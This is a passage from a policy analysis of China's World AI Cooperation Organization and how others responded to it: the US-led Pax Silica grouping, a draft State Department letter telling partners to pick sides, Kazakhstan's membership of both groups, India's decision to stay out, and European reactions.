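| Training | Officials copy rules from WAICO courses into national law | China runs its usual courses under a new name |
| Standards | Laws and tenders cite WAICO documents | Laws and tenders cite the ISO, the IEC and the ITU |
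| Money | Several members pay for joint projects | China funds projects country by country |

The UN votes need to be compared with those from earlier years, because many WAICO members leaned towards Beijing before they signed. *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won’t Last* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy school, describes the members as countries "already in China's strategic ecosystem", although that is too strong for Brazil. If the members that already leaned towards Beijing vote with China next year, WAICO may not be the reason.

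So far the container view fits the facts better. This is only weak evidence against WAICO, since almost any organisation would look empty less than five months after its signing ceremony. Graylin suggests watching for its first substantive work programme, and for any request for observer status from a member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies.

### Whether developing countries will follow China's lead

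In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had neither explicitly endorsed China's AI diplomacy nor backed the new institutions it proposed. This was a fair description then, but out of date within two months. Dozens of developing countries have now backed the World AI Cooperation Organization as directly as they can short of ratifying.

More fundamentally, Basu argues that developing countries are unlikely to align fully with China's state-controlled vision of technology. He bases this on the past decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy over cyberspace. China long objected to the internet rules that the United States had brokered, but few other countries at first adopted its own approach, which includes the Great Firewall that blocks foreign websites. Developing countries have since worked with China, the European Union and the United States as it suited them.

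Basu also describes how internet shutdowns, content blocking and online surveillance have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia as well as to Iran and Russia. He attributes this mainly to domestic politics, not to governments copying China. Governments can therefore adopt practices that China favours without endorsing its vision, and the harm to people who lose internet access during a protest is much the same either way.

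The signings do not refute Basu's claim, partly because it is modest. Joining WAICO does not require a government to accept China's view of censorship or state control. Indonesia signed while calling for AI that no single power monopolises, and Brazil, Senegal and Serbia also belong to GPAI. Governments that wanted to align fully with Beijing would have little reason to keep both memberships. Partial alignment is much more likely on particular questions, such as how far a state may control what AI systems output, and the signings do not rule it out.

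### Open models that Beijing could withhold

China's appeal as a partner also depends on its open-weight models, and it may restrict access to them. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a comment from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that China's bid to lead AI governance would gain little support without these popular models. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have been downloaded nearly a billion times. But the Financial Times has reported that Chinese agencies discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download the companies' model weights.

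The reports leave it unclear what Beijing will do. Leaders of Chinese AI companies told Graylin they faced no government pressure to close their models. He offers three explanations: the companies may not have heard about the planned restrictions yet, officials may disagree among themselves, or the restrictions may be narrower than a general ban.

Chinese companies may also close their models for commercial reasons. Alicia García Herrero, chief Asia-Pacific economist at the investment bank Natixis, points out in the CEIAS collection that a company can't charge much for a model that anyone can download. Alex He adds that openness helps China while it is catching up, but that companies would have more reason to protect their best models if they took the lead.

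WAICO's members have little protection if China stops releasing open-source models. Alex He found no explicit commitment to such models in Xi's speech, the conference chair's statement or the announcement of WAICO's launch. The agreement only encourages members to develop open-source AI together. Governments could keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon fall behind. A member that had built its public services around Chinese AI might then have to accept Beijing's terms for the next version.

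## How the United States, Europe and India responded

Governments outside WAICO have said much less about it than its critics have. The United States has built its own group and drafted a warning that partners cannot belong to both it and WAICO. India sent officials to Shanghai but did not sign, and most European governments have taken no public position.

### The American alternative

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before Li Qiang proposed WAICO in a speech. One of the plan's aims was to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, including those that set technical standards.

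The administration went further in February 2026, when Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty" at India's AI Impact Summit, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In practice, this meant buying American technology, as White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in New Delhi that the administration wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upwards, India's World reported.

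The United States has not boycotted every forum, however. A White House adviser spoke at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, mainly about AI adoption and economic growth, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

The main American alternative to WAICO is Pax Silica, a non-binding grouping that aims to secure the supply of what AI depends on, including minerals, energy, chips and models. Seven countries launched it in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, lists 25 signatories as of August 2026.

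Signers of the *Pax Silica Declaration* agree on the need to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The text does not name China or forbid signers from joining other organisations.

The United States and 34 other governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate, looser text formally titled the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, at a Pax Silica summit in Washington in June 2026. The signatories support "pro-growth" regulation, plan to cooperate on energy, minerals and chips, and say they will explore exporting their AI technology together. A government can sign the statement without joining Pax Silica, as Bahrain did, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

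Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy" (quoted in Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026)). WAICO is closer to the kind of bureaucracy Helberg was criticising, since it has a treaty and will have a council and secretariat. Pax Silica mostly offers investment and a place in supply chains, while WAICO offers training and a say in rules.

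The amount of funding for the American offer is unclear. The State Department announced in March that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica fund. Eight months later, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent.

### The letter asking partners to choose

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the signers of the AI Opportunity Statement. According to a reprint of the story, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), the draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". It described signing the Pax Silica Declaration as a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with those of Pax Silica. A US official told Reuters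 that the aim was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways".

There is a reasonable argument for this position, since Washington wants Pax Silica's members to coordinate export controls and invest in shared projects, which requires them to trust each other with sensitive technology. If a member passed chips or technical knowledge to China, every other member's controls would be less effective. The official found it hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative that China had designed to advance a competing vision.

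The word "duplicative" is harder to defend, because a supply-chain grouping and a body for training officials do different jobs. Washington would also be requiring governments to stay out of other AI organisations, a condition that neither of its own texts contains. Governments that signed the non-binding declaration in June did not agree to that.

Under the qualification about conflicting expectations, a partner that belongs to WAICO could argue that the organisation expects nothing of it that conflicts with Pax Silica. Washington would struggle to prove otherwise while WAICO has no work programme.

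The State Department may also never send the letter in this form. The draft was undated and did not mention China or WAICO. Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether officials would change it first, and the department refused to comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". A week later, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) noted that the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position.

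The letter was still unsent on 9 November, according to the Astana Times opinion article *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026). No widely reported account since then describes a final version, although American diplomats could have delivered the same message privately.

China answered the report within days. Its embassy in Washington told Reuters that it opposed politicising trade and technology, and that such actions would "only stifle global AI advances". The state newspaper China Daily defended countries' right to choose their own partners in its editorial *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026). Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies accused Washington of "drawing a digital curtain" to split the world market, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just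 as Washington tells countries to choose*.

China has a fair point about choice, since any state can join WAICO and no known term of its agreement requires members to leave other groups. But China gives up little by being open while it is trying to recruit partners of the United States. It has also used other countries' dependence on it against them. Reuters notes that China retaliated in last year's tariff war by exploiting its near-monopolies over critical minerals, which is one of the main reasons Washington wanted a supply-chain grouping.

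### Kazakhstan in both groups

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 25 June 2026, according to *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026). Three weeks later, Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai. It had also signed the AI Opportunity Statement, according to the press release *Kazakhstan Joins Pax Silica and AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026).

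A second overlap may still be found. The published lists of WAICO's members name only 37 of the 38. Pax Silica had only 24 signatories when 35 governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement, so at least 11 of those governments were outside it. Any WAICO member among them would also be on the letter's address list, though press reports about the letter mention only Kazakhstan.

In *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an October 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Assel Bitabar argues that Kazakhstan needs technology from both the United States and China and wants a say in the rules for AI. Oil makes up about half of the country's exports. The government hopes AI will improve the rest of the economy and become an export industry, but Kazakhstan can't supply the necessary chips, models and data centres on its own.

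Both of Kazakhstan's national supercomputers run on American chips, Nvidia's H200 processors, and the first started late because the country had to wait for a US export licence. Kazakhstan also plans a $10 billion group of data centres in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz with the American developer Firebird. Madiyev says the centres will run 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Two Kazakh-language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, build on weights that Meta published.

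China is Kazakhstan's neighbour, one of its largest trading partners and a supplier of some of its AI technology. Alekeyev writes that Kazakhstan launched its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI. Teachers across the country gained access to generative AI through OpenAI licences. Using both Chinese and American suppliers fits what Kazakh diplomats call a "multi-vector" foreign policy of keeping useful relations with competing powers without allying exclusively with any of them.

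Alekeyev thinks Astana is trying to give China a Kazakh presence in its new institution and the United States a platform for promoting its preferred norms. Those norms include the Washington Model, a set of voluntary AI safety rules that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House in September. Kazakhstan can also use its minerals to bargain. It produced about 40 percent of the world's mined uranium in 2025 and supplied 28 percent of the uranium delivered to American civilian reactors, according to The Times of Central Asia.

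By September, the American broadcaster RFE/RL was reporting that Kazakhstan faced pressure to choose between the United States and China on AI (*In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side*). Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, said the country was unlikely to give up AI cooperation with China. He thought much would depend on whether Washington made technological alignment a condition of partnership.

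Export licences give Washington much more leverage over Kazakhstan than Pax Silica membership does. Losing access to Nvidia's chips could stop the Ekibastuz project, while expulsion from the non-binding group would mean losing some prestige and investment opportunities. Expelling Kazakhstan would also damage Pax Silica, whose purpose is to secure minerals, although the uranium trade could continue without the group.

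The United States could sensibly judge each WAICO project separately. If Kazakhstan let Chinese laboratories use American chips at Ekibastuz as part of a WAICO research programme, the United States would have good reason to object, because its export controls are meant to prevent that. A WAICO course for Kazakh civil servants would create no comparable problem. Conditions in each export licence could prevent Chinese access to the chips without forcing Kazakhstan to leave WAICO.

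Kazakhstan has not announced that it will leave either group, and its government has not commented publicly on the letter. American projects there have continued. On 2 October, seven weeks after the Reuters report, Kazakhtelecom and Firebird's Kazakh company signed an initial agreement to build a data centre, according to RUSI.

On 15 November, ten Pax Silica countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which proposed five working groups on topics including AI adoption and technology security. Kazakhstan did not sign, but neither did the European Union or Germany, so Kazakhstan's absence is poor evidence that Washington has begun to exclude the country.

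### Why India stayed out

India sent a delegation to WAIC at joint secretary level, a senior civil-service rank, but did not sign the WAICO agreement. Brazil, Russia, China and South Africa signed, which left India as the only one of the five original BRICS countries outside the organization. Three newer BRICS members, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Iran, also joined.

The Indian government does not seem to have publicly explained its decision. India's World attributes it to concerns about Chinese influence in critical technologies and to poor relations between India and China. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion article by a fellow at an Indian policy institute, suggests that India may have had security concerns and may have been uncomfortable with WAICO's position as an alternative to Western frameworks. Both explanations are plausible, but they come from commentators, not officials.

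American pressure is probably not the main reason for India's reluctance to join WAICO. Before the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation's 2025 summit in China, Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China’s Global AI Body* reported that India would probably support dialogue on AI governance but avoid joining WAICO. The report came out several months before Pax Silica existed and a year before the draft letter. It also described an Indian plan to promote inclusive AI governance through its own summit, which suggests India wanted to lead rather than help build a Chinese institution.

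India has since moved closer to Washington. It signed the Pax Silica Declaration at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that this occasion was chosen because Pax Silica was always more about AI than semiconductors. India also signed the AI Opportunity Statement, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026), and the San Francisco Declaration in November. India would lose its place in Pax Silica if it joined WAICO and Washington enforced the draft's rule.

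The decision has critics at home. A commentator in The Week argues that India could lose influence over AI rules while its BRICS partners coordinate through WAICO, and that frequent US policy changes make Western cooperation unreliable. China plans to expand WAICO's work through BRICS and the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. India belongs to both, so it will probably have to deal with WAICO anyway.

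Staying out of WAICO does not keep Chinese AI out of India. India's World reports that some Indian startups develop products on American models and then switch to cheaper Chinese ones. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation warns that a foreign government could shut down access to either "overnight". Joining WAICO would not remove this risk. Building its own AI capacity would do more to protect India, but it spent only 3.79 billion of the 20 billion rupees it had set aside for AI in the year to March 2026.

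India could also seek observer status, which WAICO's Council may grant to any non-member state, according to SESEC. Observers can usually attend an organisation's meetings and follow its plans without taking on members' obligations. There is no public sign that India has asked for this status, and WAICO has not published rules for observers.

### European silence and Serbia's signature

The European Commission and the governments of the United Kingdom, France and Germany do not seem to have taken a public position on WAICO. They may be waiting for its first programmes, or may not think it important enough to comment on, so their silence is not evidence of opposition.

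Their membership of Pax Silica is also weak evidence of their views on WAICO, because they all joined before any country had signed the WAICO agreement. The United Kingdom was a founder, and the European Union, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined in June, according to Tanner and colleagues.

SESEC, the European standards bodies' office in China, has given the closest thing to an institutional European reaction. It thinks WAICO deserves attention, partly because of the organization's size. It cites a Chinese estimate that 37 members account for nearly half of the world's territory and population. On current estimates, those countries have a smaller share of the world's population, about 40 percent, and well over a third of those people live in China.

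Europe also disagrees with Washington about digital sovereignty. In Europe the phrase mostly means control over infrastructure and data, according to The Next Web, while China uses it to mean that each state may choose its own technology without outside interference. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Helberg called the push for homegrown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive".

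The European argument became stronger in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department briefly restricted foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's newest models. Axios reported that the European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty. Saif Khan, a former US official, predicted that such decisions would push much of the world at least slightly towards Chinese open-weight models. European governments can distrust American control over AI without wanting to join a Chinese-led body. At the UN dialogue in Geneva, the European Union instead called for an independent scientific basis for AI policy and warned against a race to the bottom.

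Serbia is the main European exception. Russia and Belarus also signed, but they are politically distant from the European Union, whereas Serbia has been a candidate for membership since 2012. Georgia, a candidate since 2023, signed through its ambassador in Beijing, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Georgia's accession process has stalled, so Serbia's signature is more surprising. The Serbian government's reasons for signing have received little coverage abroad.

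The European Union expects candidate countries to bring their foreign policies gradually into line with its own. It has no public position on WAICO, so it would be hard to accuse Serbia of departing from one. A more practical difficulty would arise if Serbia joined the Union, because it would then have to apply the EU AI Act. If WAICO only recommends standards, Serbia could ignore any that conflict with European law. If WAICO ever makes binding rules, Serbia might have to choose between those rules and European law.

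### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

Washington's Asian partners have also mostly said little about WAICO. *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026), a press release from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, stresses economic security cooperation among "like-minded countries" and does not mention WAICO. South Korea, where Xi promoted the idea in 2025, does not seem to have taken a public position either.

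| Government | Joined Pax Silica | Signed San Francisco Declaration | Public response to WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | December 2025 | Yes | Draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" |
| United Kingdom | December 2025 | Yes | None widely reported |
| Japan | December 2025 | Yes | None widely reported |
| South Korea | December 2025 | Yes | None widely reported |
| Singapore | December 2025 | Yes | Considering an invitation |
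| India | February 2026 | Yes | Sent officials to WAIC, did not sign |
| European Union | June 2026 | No | None widely reported |
| Germany | June 2026 | No | None widely reported |
| Kazakhstan | June 2026 | No | Signed |

Singapore is the government to watch, because it helped found Pax Silica and has not ruled out accepting China's invitation to join WAICO. If it joined, Washington would face a harder decision than it does with Kazakhstan. Pax Silica would lose a founder and an important centre of the chip trade if Washington expelled Singapore, but letting it stay would make it almost impossible to apply the draft letter's rule to anyone else.
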